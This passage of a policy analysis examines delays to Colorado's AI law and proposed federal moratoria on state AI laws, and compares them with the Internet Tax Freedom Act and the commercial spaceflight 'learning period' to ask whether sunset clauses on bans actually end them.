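Under the April agreement, Weiser partly controlled the timetable, since xAI's 28 days would not begin until he had adopted rules. The replacement law took away much of that control because it required rules by 1 January 2027. His department published a draft in August, revised it in October after receiving more than sixty comments, and adopted the final version on 19 November.

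The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) explains how the rules limit the exception that lets companies refuse human review when it is not commercially reasonable. A company that refuses must support its decision with specific evidence, and the relevant factors include possible harm to the person as well as cost. The rules become final twenty days after publication, so the state must publish them by 12 December for them to be final by 1 January.

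If the 28 days run from 19 November, xAI has until 17 December to file its request. It had apparently not filed by early December, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) points out that xAI may never file. In that case, no ruling would start the last fourteen days, and the parties or the court would probably have to settle when enforcement can begin.

If xAI instead files and the court refuses an injunction on 1 March 2027, the attorney general could pursue violations from 16 March. But the attorney general would usually have to give a company sixty days to correct a violation first, so most cases could not begin before mid-May. The sixty-day rule expires in 2030 and does not protect companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

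Nobody can enforce the new duties until the hold ends, because only the attorney general can enforce them and the law creates no new right for individuals to sue. The state does not appear to expect much enforcement even afterwards. For the year to June 2027, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to carry out the law, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 of an extra employee.

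Read literally, the replacement law does not repeal the 2024 law's duties until 1 January 2027, so they appear to have been in force since 30 June 2026. This has made little practical difference, because the hold covers them too. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026) instead describes the 2024 law as scrapped before it could take effect.

### Whether the delay repaired the law or removed it

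Supporters describe the replacement as a repair. Senate President James Coleman said it reflected "years of work" and was reasonable for businesses to comply with (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The history partly supports him. Polis asked for changes on the day he signed the first law, and legislators tried to rewrite it in August 2025, months before the executive order and the lawsuit. Several task forces also preceded the new law, according to a summary by legislative staff (Vivek, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The two representatives who led the first bill through the House co-sponsored its replacement.

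The claim that nobody could have complied with the 2024 law is harder to support. Companies had no detailed rules from the attorney general, but the law let them base their risk management on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework or on an existing international standard. That gave them more guidance than European companies still waiting for harmonised standards. Since the state never enforced the duties, nobody found out which were impractical rather than merely unwelcome.

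Evidence also suggests that the delay helped the law's opponents. Without it, the duties would have begun more than two months before xAI sued. During the delay, the president issued an executive order that singled out Colorado's law, according to Jacobs's *xAI sues Colorado over AI law*, and the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* said the case might lead to amendments or another delay. The replacement law then dropped both provisions that the Justice Department had challenged: the duty to prevent unintended differences between groups and the exemption for promoting diversity. The National Law Review attributes the effort to replace the law partly to federal pressure.

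The wish to rewrite the law was there from the start, so federal pressure cannot have created it. That pressure may help explain why legislators agreed in May 2026 after failing to do so the previous August, and why they removed the duty of care instead of narrowing it. But the law was due to take effect on 30 June, which also gave them a reason to settle, and if it had kept its original February date, xAI could have sued before then.

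The delay's clearest effect was to keep the law untested. If the duties had applied from February, legislators would have had about three months of experience with them by May, including the first impact assessments. Companies that had already paid to comply might have defended some of the requirements. When legislators chose which duties to drop, they had little more evidence of how the duties would work than they'd had in 2024.

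## Proposed federal pauses on American state AI laws

The European Union and Colorado each delayed their own rules, so the legislators who ordered the delay could also have ended it. With a federal ban on state AI laws, Congress would stop fifty other legislatures from acting. Voters who wanted a rule in their state could not get one by electing different state officials until the ban expired or Congress lifted it.

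Congress usually preempts (displaces) state laws in order to replace them with a federal rule. In May 2025, however, the House of Representatives proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws without offering a federal rule in their place. Members of Congress and the White House have since produced several other versions, but Congress has passed none of them.

| Version | State laws affected | Term | Federal rules in their place | If nobody acts |
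|---|---|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | Most laws restricting AI or automated decisions | Ten years | None | The ban ends after ten years |
| Final Senate version, mid-2025 | Similar, with more exemptions, and only in states that take certain broadband money | Five years | None | The ban ends after five years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws that federal agencies consider "onerous" | No fixed term | None so far | The order stays in force |
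| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that impose "undue burdens" | None, as it is only advice | Recommendations to Congress | State laws stand |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Three years | Safety plans, audits and incident reports for the largest developers | The ban and these federal duties end together |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | None given in the sponsors' summary | Similar duties, plus emergency powers | The ban continues, unless the bill sets an end date |

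### The 2025 moratorium

The House put its ban in a large budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban covered state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI, but not laws that made AI easier to use. It would therefore have stopped states from adding safeguards aimed at AI.

In the Senate, a budget bill has to deal with spending and revenue, so supporters led by Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the ban to a $42.45 billion federal programme for extending broadband. *Scalise* (2025) explains in Broadband Breakfast that the bill offered another $500 million for AI development, but not to states that regulated AI companies heavily. Democrats argued that the wording also let the Commerce Department take back money from the existing programme. Winter and Bullock point out that a state could have escaped the ban by refusing the broadband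 funds. Each state could therefore have reversed the pause for itself, but this would have been harder for states that needed the money more.

Although the moratorium's term had been shortened, the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, forced a vote. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because almost all the ban's supporters must have voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Blackburn did not reject preemption altogether. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that she later drafted a bill that would displace state laws conflicting with its own federal rules. Adam Thierer, the advocate of permissionless innovation, told Roll Call that the main objection to the moratorium had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing" (*What to watch from Trump’s national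 AI standard*, 2026).

Republican leaders considered putting a ban on state AI laws in the annual defence bill but gave up in December 2025 after Democrats and several Republican governors and members of Congress objected.

### The executive order and the White House framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot preempt state law without authority from Congress, so the order relies on lawsuits, funding and existing agency powers.

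Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state AI laws and deny those states the broadband money left over after construction, expected to total about $21 billion nationwide. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard.

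Jung notes that only the Justice Department had completed its assigned work by the deadline of 11 March 2026. The Commerce Department still had not published its list in late June, and this delay also held up the disclosure standard. On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the draft treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

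Jung counts the pause in enforcing Colorado's first AI law as the task force's first victory, but the state's attorney general had agreed to the pause. Other states might refuse, and the task force would then have to prove each law unconstitutional in a separate lawsuit.

The administration can also discourage a state law before it passes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable bill". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This pause has no legal basis and no end date, but Utah's legislators can end it at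 any time. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June and plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

On 20 March 2026, the White House released a four-page legislative framework asking Congress for a statute that sets a "minimally burdensome national standard". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the proposed statute would preempt state laws on developers' liability and would not create a new regulator. The framework itself imposes no duties and preempts no state laws, as the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* notes. In the December order, Trump had already said that the legislation should not preempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or the states' own use of AI.

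### Three years in exchange for federal duties

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted federal duties for AI developers, and Trahan, who had favoured more oversight, accepted a ban on state laws. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded Trahan to support the bill.

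The federal duties would apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, in statute and authorise $100 million a year for it.

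In return, states could not regulate the "development" of a model, meaning what its developer does before release, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still regulate how people use AI. Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that Trahan's office named two California laws that would be at least partly displaced, one on summaries of training data and one on watermarks. The office also said that the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

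Bullock expects courts to read the ban more broadly. If a company can obey a state law only by changing how it trains its model, a court might decide that the law regulates development, even if the text mentions only deployment. The Supreme Court reasoned this way about a California law against selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs, holding that it was in effect a command to slaughterhouses, which states had no power to regulate. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's new law and a Texas law against developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also displace rules protecting children from chatbots. So although Bullock considers the draft's federal rules the best yet proposed, he concludes that the draft as a whole would do more harm than good.

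On 23 July the sponsors introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower ban. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas the bill regulates. This is close to the one-for-one exchange Bullock had recommended. The summary says the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" suggests that existing state laws might survive.

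The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding that the danger continued, so the default here favours the developer.

The new bill weakened the deadline in the June draft, which required developers to hire outside assessors within a year of enactment. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the year begins only when the Commerce Department licenses the first assessor able to take the work, and the bill sets no latest date for that. The department must write its licensing rules within 180 days, but it missed the deadline in Trump's order by more than three months. If the ban on state rules took effect immediately, delays at the department could leave the largest developers without this assessment while states were unable to require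 their own.

### Why the length of a ban matters

A hypothetical example shows how shortening the proposed ban on state AI laws from ten years to five and then three would affect the wait for a rule. Suppose a serious harm comes to light one year into the ban. At the end of each following year, there is a 10% chance that Congress lifts the ban or passes its own rule. If it does neither, states regulate as soon as the ban expires. The average wait for a rule, from the time the harm comes to light, is 6.1 years under a ten-year ban, 3.4 years under a five-year ban and 1.9 years under a three-year ban.

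If Congress instead has a 50% chance of acting each year, the waits are about 2.0, 1.9 and 1.5 years, so the length of the ban matters much less. People who expect Congress to stay deadlocked therefore have the most reason to oppose a long ban.

The technology and the politics can change a lot even in three years. Bullock writes that for months the Trump administration dismissed concerns about AI and national security. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, senior officials began to consider requiring licences for advanced models. On 12 June the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a similar model, Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. A law written in March to suit the administration's views would no longer have matched them by June.

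Fiefia told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia and 202 other state legislators, from 42 states in all, had already signed a letter opposing the June draft's freeze. They expected technology companies to use the freeze in court against a wide range of state measures. Bullock worries more about laws that do not exist yet, because rules that were politically unrealistic in 2026 may win support by 2028 as the risks become clearer.

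A short ban also gives companies less of the certainty that makes preemption attractive to them. A developer that stops preparing for state rules might have to start again three years later, so companies need a long ban or an expectation of renewal to get that certainty.

### Would a ban be hard to reverse?

Winter and Bullock oppose a broad ban on state AI laws because it would remove options that the country may need. Congress passes few laws, so they think it would be unlikely to repeal a ban or to follow it with substantial federal rules. They accept that the federal government should eventually take the lead on advanced AI, and call state transparency laws a second-best solution. But they think it would be foolish to remove those laws while no federal standard exists to replace them.

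According to Winter and Bullock, Congress has always decided how to regulate an emerging technology before displacing state laws on it. They want Congress to do the same for AI, one issue at a time. If Congress decided that an activity needed no rules at all, it could still bar states from regulating that activity, as it did for airlines in 1978.

Their argument is strongest against a permanent ban. If a ban has a sunset clause, it ends when Congress does nothing. Both the House ban and the final Senate version had end dates, so the argument about repeal shows only that either would have been hard to lift early. Their other prediction still holds, because a sunset clause would not help Congress pass a federal standard. The ban might even reduce the pressure to write one, because companies would already have relief from state laws.

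A sunset clause does not guarantee that a ban will end. Congress extended the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a temporary ban on taxing internet access, several times before making it permanent. Supporters of AI preemption have repeatedly sought to attach it to larger bills, first the budget and defence bills and then, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, a package on children's online safety. They could try to renew a ban the same way, and few members of Congress would want to vote down a defence budget over one clause.

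The June draft would make renewal more likely still. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the transparency and auditing duties would expire along with the ban. The testing body's authority would also end after three years. If most members of Congress in 2030 wanted to keep the audits but let states regulate again, they would have to pass a new law separating the audits from the ban, and supporters of the ban could refuse to extend one without the other. Bullock fears that the draft could lock in a framework from 2026 "indefinitely". This joint expiry makes the fear reasonable, even though the draft's text allows only three years.

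If Congress did not renew a pause, state laws still on the books would presumably become enforceable again, while states without such laws would have to start from the beginning.

### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of a pause argue that AI companies sell the same model across the country and should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Matt Schruers, its chief executive, gives the example of state laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. He says such conflicts can be especially costly for small firms and may lead some to withdraw from a state.

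This is a real problem, but the 2026 proposals would do little to solve it. They concern how developers build advanced models and would leave privacy law and most rules on use in place. The FRONTIER Act would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which few small firms could afford to train.

Conflicts are harder to find among the laws on advanced models. Bullock describes the transparency requirements of California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. But California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while the other two states give 72 hours. A company that always reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. Winter and Bullock call the burden of conflicting rules for frontier development "almost purely hypothetical".

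CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate is also of little use for judging preemption limited to model development, which would leave most rules for businesses adopting AI unchanged.

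The better argument for national rules is that states lack the means to supervise AI developers. Illinois, for instance, requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards for auditors. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects competition to favour the least demanding ones. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards. Congress could create such federal rules without banning stricter state ones.

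Supporters also argue that delaying preemption could be hard to reverse. Jung said at an event covered by Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", because states keep adopting different laws. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, have defended state authority by opposing the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws.

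This weakens Winter and Bullock's advice to wait, since they assume that Congress will always be able to preempt state laws later. Congress will keep the legal power to do so, but more states and voters will have something to lose. However, if Congress waits too long to preempt, companies bear the cost of extra rules that are already in operation and whose effects people can study, whereas a ban on state laws that lasts too long may expose people to a harm that no state has been allowed to address.

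### After the November 2026 elections

Obernolte had hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027.

On 19 November Trahan published a plan to rewrite the bill with "floor preemption". Federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. States could then respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress, so the bill would no longer defer state action. Courts or officials would still have to decide which laws are stricter. A state might, for example, require reports within 48 hours instead of 72 but cover fewer kinds of incident. A floor would also preserve much of the variation between state laws that companies want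 to remove.

Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Not all Democrats share her approach. In June, House Democrats' commission on AI said that the earlier draft could not be "the basis for productive dialogue", and its co-chair Valerie Foushee denounced every attempt to preempt the states. Since the election, leading Democrats have said more about investigating AI companies and the administration than about a national standard.

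Members of both parties have been trying to use this year's defence bill to tighten controls on exports of AI chips to China. States may move faster than Congress. In November, Democrats won full control of six more state governments and gained the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

The executive order remains in force, and the Justice Department can keep suing states under it. The new majorities could pass a bill to cancel the order, but Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which the Democrats do not have on their own.

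## Two earlier American moratoria and the record of sunset clauses

The federal moratoria on state AI laws proposed in 2025 had end dates, as did the three-year ban in the June 2026 draft. Congress has extended two older bans past their original end dates. In 1998 it banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, and that ban is now permanent. In 2004 it barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making most safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft until 2012, and that ban now runs to January 2028.

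### A three-year tax ban that became permanent

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Representative Chris Cox, a California Republican, wrote the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. It barred state and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access, such as a sales tax on the monthly bill. It also barred two states from taxing the same online purchase without crediting each other's tax, and barred any state from taxing a book more heavily online than in a shop.

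The thirteen states that already taxed internet access could continue to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016), a briefing for members of Congress. This grandfathering was unusual because Congress exempted older taxes from a new ban, rather than older products from a new rule as the EU does.

| Year of the law | New end date of the ban | Other changes |
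|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 November 2003 | None |
| 2004 | 1 November 2007 | Ban covers broadband over telephone lines (DSL) but not internet phone calls |
| 2007 | 1 November 2014 | States that had repealed their tax lose the right to bring it back |
| 2014 (two laws) | 11 December 2014, then 1 October 2015 | None |
| 2015 (three laws) | 11 December 2015, then 22 December 2015, then 1 October 2016 | None |
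| 2016 | No end date | Exemption for states already taxing ends on 30 June 2020 |

The first extension met little resistance. Both chambers passed it by voice vote (Congressional Research Service, 2001), and it changed only the expiration date. By 2003 supporters wanted to make the ban permanent. The House passed a bill to do so that September, and a Senate committee had already approved a similar one (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

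The full Senate could not agree. Some states had begun to tax DSL, arguing that it was a telecommunications service, which the ban did not cover. Lamar Alexander, a Republican senator from Tennessee, proposed another two years of the ban with one change, to treat telephone and cable companies equally. In 2004 Congress set the ban to end in 2007, extended it to DSL and left states free to tax internet phone calls.

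Congress later extended the ban routinely. It did so five times in 2014 and 2015, once for eleven days, mostly through clauses in government funding bills. Congress passed a permanent ban in February 2016 as part of a customs enforcement law. *Senate pulls the plug on taxing Internet access*, by the National Association of Counties (NACo), describes the clause, which was not in the underlying bill, as "air-dropped" into the final text. The Senate approved the law by 75 votes to 20 (Cowan 2016, *Congress approves permanent Internet access tax ban*).

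Senator Dick Durbin had been holding up the clause. EY (2016) reports that he gave way after the Senate majority leader assured him of a vote later that year on a separate bill on sales tax for online purchases. The president of the broadband companies' trade association praised the law for "avoiding the need for periodic renewals" (Next TV, *Permanent Internet Access Tax Ban Clears Congress*).

The argument for the ban had changed by then. Wyden had originally wanted to help a young digital economy grow. In *Wyden Praises Permanent Ban on Internet Taxes*, published by his office, he pointed to the hundreds of thousands of jobs in online commerce and said that something that works ought to be permanent. If an industry's youth justifies a pause and its later success justifies keeping it, it is hard to say what evidence would ever end the pause.

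### What happened when the tax ban lapsed

The ban lapsed twice, first from 21 October to 28 November 2001. The second lapse began on 1 November 2003 (Maguire and Noto 2005, *Internet Taxation*) and lasted until Congress passed the next extension in December 2004.

States therefore had their power back for more than a year. Internet News' *'Net Tax Ban Renewal Hopes Fade for 2003* noted that every internet connection was now open to taxation, but most state legislatures would not meet again until mid-January or February. It expected them to hesitate even then, while Congress considered a new ban. Mark (2003), in *'Net Access Tax Debate Will Have to Wait*, thought no state was likely to act. Both articles date from the start of the lapse, so they report what people expected rather than what states did in 2004. But the reasoning is sound, because a legislator who expects a ban to return has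 little reason to spend months on a law that it would cancel. A ban can therefore continue to discourage rules after it expires.

States that had taxed internet access before October 1998 did much better than those that had waited. Seven were still collecting the tax in 2016, raising a combined $563 million a year, although North Dakota had already voted to end its tax the following year. Their early laws gave them more than twenty years of revenue that other states could not raise. States that expect a federal ban on AI laws with a similar exemption would therefore have a reason to pass their own quickly, before they know much about what those laws should contain.

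The exemption did not last. The 2007 law barred states that had repealed their taxes from reinstating them, and the 2016 law gave the remaining states about four years to phase theirs out. By then only seven states had revenue to lose, and they faced opposition from a national industry and its customers.

### Whether the tax ban is a model for AI

CCIA, the technology trade group that favours a single national AI rulebook, calls the 1998 act a "proven strategy". CCIA's *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025) estimates the economic losses the ban prevented. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, had calculated that state taxes adding 2.5% to the price of broadband would reduce the number of connections by about 5 million. CCIA uses three studies of connectivity and growth to convert this into a loss of about $48 billion in GDP in 2014. About 17% of extra GDP becomes federal tax revenue, so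 the ban would have brought the federal government over $8 billion that year.

The direction of the effect is plausible, since taxes usually reduce sales. The size is much less certain. The calculation assumes that households that would give up broadband over a 2.5% price rise contribute as much to the economy as other subscribers. Cost also kept few people offline. The Congressional Research Service cites survey evidence from 2013 in which only about 6% gave it as their reason for not using the internet. The money also went to a different government. The briefing quotes an estimate that the ban could cost states and localities up to $6.5 billion a year if all of them would otherwise have applied their sales taxes.

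The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, rejects the comparison with AI. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) argues that the 1998 act covered only taxation, a well-defined activity, and included explicit guidelines and a sunset provision. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have reached employment, health care, housing and elections, and it defined AI so broadly that it could have covered almost any computer program. It would also have let private companies sue to enforce the ban, so states might have spent years in court over what it meant.

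The sunset provision is the weakest part of this contrast, because the AI moratorium also had one, and the tax ban continued despite its own. The point about scope is much stronger. Even a ban on one kind of tax led to disputes over DSL and internet phone calls, because the technology changed after Congress wrote its definitions. A ban on regulating AI would face far more changes of this sort.

Waiting also does a different kind of harm in the two cases. States that could not tax internet access in 2005 could raise the money some other way, and if the ban had ended, they could have started taxing every subscriber within months. But a state barred from regulating a hiring tool in 2027 cannot give rejected applicants their chance back in 2030. The tax ban remained almost fully reversible in practice, and Congress always had the legal power to end it. It became permanent for political reasons,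 as its supporters found a majority each time.

### Flying at your own risk

The spaceflight ban, which officials call a "learning period", leaves much of the FAA's authority intact. The agency licenses commercial launches and re-entries to protect people on the ground and other aircraft. It sets qualifications for crews, because a crew that loses control could endanger the public, and it requires life support and fire suppression. But with few exceptions it may not make rules to protect the people on board.

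Passengers have informed consent instead. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* lists what a company must give them in writing: a statement that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, the known hazards and the possibility of unknown ones, and the safety record of the vehicle and of others that have carried people. Passengers must be able to ask questions, and the company keeps their signed forms. Passengers must also sign waivers, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), passengers, companies and the government each give up claims against the others. The waivers largely rule out the lawsuits that Dickinson and Frazier would rely on in the absence of rules.

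Consent is a better substitute for regulation in space tourism than in most uses of AI, because a space tourist knows about the rocket and can decline to board it. Still, Becker, a policy researcher at RAND, argues in SpaceNews that passengers may lack the information to judge how safe a flight is. Safety records are so short that one more accident would have doubled the rate of catastrophic failure in suborbital launches, which the 2025 briefing puts at 2.78% (one failure in 36 launches). As a customer, NASA has bargaining power that a tourist lacks, and it requires designs with an estimated risk of losing the crew of no more than 1 in 270.

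Congress made an exception for accidents, which lets the FAA restrict a design feature or operating practice that has caused a death or serious injury, or contributed to an event that posed a high risk of one. That condition has been met once, in October 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The FAA issued no new rules, and the federal accident investigators had not recommended any. That may have been the right decision. But the exception only permits the agency to act, so a crash does not guarantee a rule, or even a published explanation for not making one.

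### Seven extensions of the spaceflight ban

Congress moved the end date from October 2012 to October 2015 and then to October 2023. Four short extensions followed, to January, March and May 2024 and to January 2025. A seventh extension moved the date to January 2028.

The first two had a reasonable basis. SpaceNews explains that Congress wanted the FAA to build its rules on experience, and hardly anyone was flying. Where harms appear only in use, as in Gans's model of learning by doing, regulators learn very little from years without flights. But flights eventually increased. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported one crewed commercial operation in each of 2019 and 2020, then 11, 9 and 12 over the next three years.

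Congress had asked for independent advice on what to do when the industry reached this point. The RAND report *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023) drew on a review of the evidence and interviews with people from companies, government and standards organisations. It recommended letting the ban expire in October 2023, giving the FAA more resources and continuing work on voluntary standards. It did not recommend any particular rule or say when the FAA should issue one. The FAA agreed that the ban could end.

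Industry disagreed. COMSTAC (2023), the FAA's panel of industry advisers, replied that only three companies had flown people, in very different vehicles and at irregular intervals. All three called the learning period "crucial". The panel wanted to rely on informed consent until flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". A SpaceX executive warned senators that premature rules could freeze the technology at an early stage and keep out safer designs.

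That is a serious objection, though the FAA had said it would set performance targets rather than prescribe designs. The panel also had a point about the evidence, because the FAA had listed signs that the industry was ready for regulation, such as its size and its progress on standards, but gave no figures to settle the matter. Ligor and colleagues criticised the same indicators as too vague to measure. Vague criteria help whichever side benefits from delay, because nobody can prove that an industry has met them.

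Voluntary standards raise a similar problem. Supporters of the ban say that standards should come first and guide the rules. The FAA answers that companies have written few standards partly because they expected no rules, and RAND did not find that the ban had helped to produce them. An industry committee disagreed in April 2025, suggesting that standards had grown about as slowly as the industry. Both explanations could be partly true. But if companies write standards because they expect rules, a ban meant to last until standards exist may prevent them from being written.

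Congress did not consider any of this as a separate question. The May 2024 extension was one clause in a five-year aviation law, which SpaceNews reports passed the House by 387 votes to 26 and the Senate by 88 to 4. The National Space Society, which supports the ban, welcomed those few months as time to pass a longer extension. The longer extension came in December 2024 in the annual defence bill, the type of bill Republican leaders later considered using to ban state AI laws. A different bill in 2024 would have forbidden passenger safety rules until several conditions were met. One condition was that officials had processed two years of licence applications on time, so understaffing at the agency might have prolonged the ban.

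### The years between the end of a ban and the first rule

The end of the learning period will not in itself give passengers any more protection. The FAA may then propose rules but, as COMSTAC points out, it does not have to make any. If it decides to, it must follow the usual public rule-making procedure and weigh costs against benefits.

In April 2023 the FAA set up a committee of industry representatives and other experts. The agency estimated that year that a final rule would take about five years from the committee's start, which meant around April 2028. The committee took two years to report, leaving roughly three years of work under that estimate. If the FAA resumes in January 2028 and can use the committee's work, a final rule might appear in early 2031. If it has to start again, the rule might appear in early 2033. Companies would then probably get some time to comply.

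The work may have to start again. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), updated in November, reports that the committee saw no "urgent need for a new safety framework" and recommended a new list of readiness indicators. The committee has since disbanded, and the FAA abolished COMSTAC in 2025, so the agency has no formal body through which industry can advise it. As the committee shows, the ban never stopped the FAA from preparing, but each extension made preparation look less urgent.

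The lead time also affects the decision to extend. By autumn 2023 a rule was more than four years away, so Congress could have let the ban expire without exposing companies to a new duty before 2028. It extended the ban anyway, which delayed the preparation more than the rule. If a legislature waits until the need for a rule is obvious before it ends a pause, it should expect the harm to continue for several more years.

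A fatal accident would speed up rulemaking. The FAA could act at once on the feature that caused it, and Congress might demand a full set of rules. Some in the industry see this as a reason to write rules beforehand, since rules written after a disaster are more likely to be hasty.

### Sunsets on rules and sunsets on bans

Scholars who defend sunset clauses mostly have a different kind of law in mind. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen treats an expiring law as a decision made in stages. Legislators try a policy, see how it works and decide again, and they bear the political burden of passing it each time instead of once. Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks particularly well, because legislators know least about a risk when they first respond to it.

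The argument that sunset clauses let legislators learn from experience works best for rules. While a rule is in force, legislators can see what it costs, who complies and what it prevents. Under a ban on rules, they can see how an industry behaves without regulation, but not how the forbidden rules would have performed. After twenty years of the learning period, the FAA still had no experience with passenger safety rules to share with Congress.

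End dates also make laws easier to pass. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel, in *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (2015), studied bills from the 2007–2008 US Congress and found that including a sunset clause raised a bill's chance of passing. An opponent may reasonably accept a policy for three years that they would not tolerate for thirty. But in the two moratoria, opponents who accepted a short ban then had to fight renewals included in spending or defence bills.

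A sunset clause requires a law's supporters to win its renewal. When the law is a ban on rules, that burden falls on the people who want to be free of regulation, rather than on those who want protection, as it would with an expiring rule. This helps those who want a rule, but less than it seems, because the end of a ban usually restores only the power to make one.

Suppose a legislature is so divided that any disputed measure has a 40% chance of passing, whichever side proposes it.

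| What expires | If nobody acts | Chance that a rule is in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | The rule ends | 40% |
| A ban that suspended an existing rule | The rule revives | 60% |
| A ban, with no rule written yet | The power to make a rule returns | 60% × 40% = 24% |

Now suppose that whoever needs a renewal can attach it to a spending bill, and that this raises the chance of renewal to 80%. An expiring rule then survives 80% of the time, a suspended rule comes back only 20% of the time, and the chance of getting a new rule after a ban falls to 8%. A legislature whose opinions stay the same can produce very different results, depending on what the sunset clause applies to and which bill carries the renewal.

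The 2025 House proposal on state AI laws would have fallen under both of the last two rows, since some states already had such laws and others did not. Some of the fifty legislatures would probably have acted soon, so a rule in at least one state would have been more likely than an FAA rule protecting passengers, which depends on a single agency.

The tax and spaceflight bans together reached sixteen end dates, and Congress continued the ban each time, twice after a lapse. This is weak evidence that bans on rules nearly always survive, because people remember these two for having lasted, and several of the renewals were stopgaps of a few weeks or months that hardly count as separate decisions. The two cases do show that an end date offers little protection against a ban continuing once an organised industry benefits from it and those who would gain from a rule are scattered or, like future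 space passengers, not yet known.

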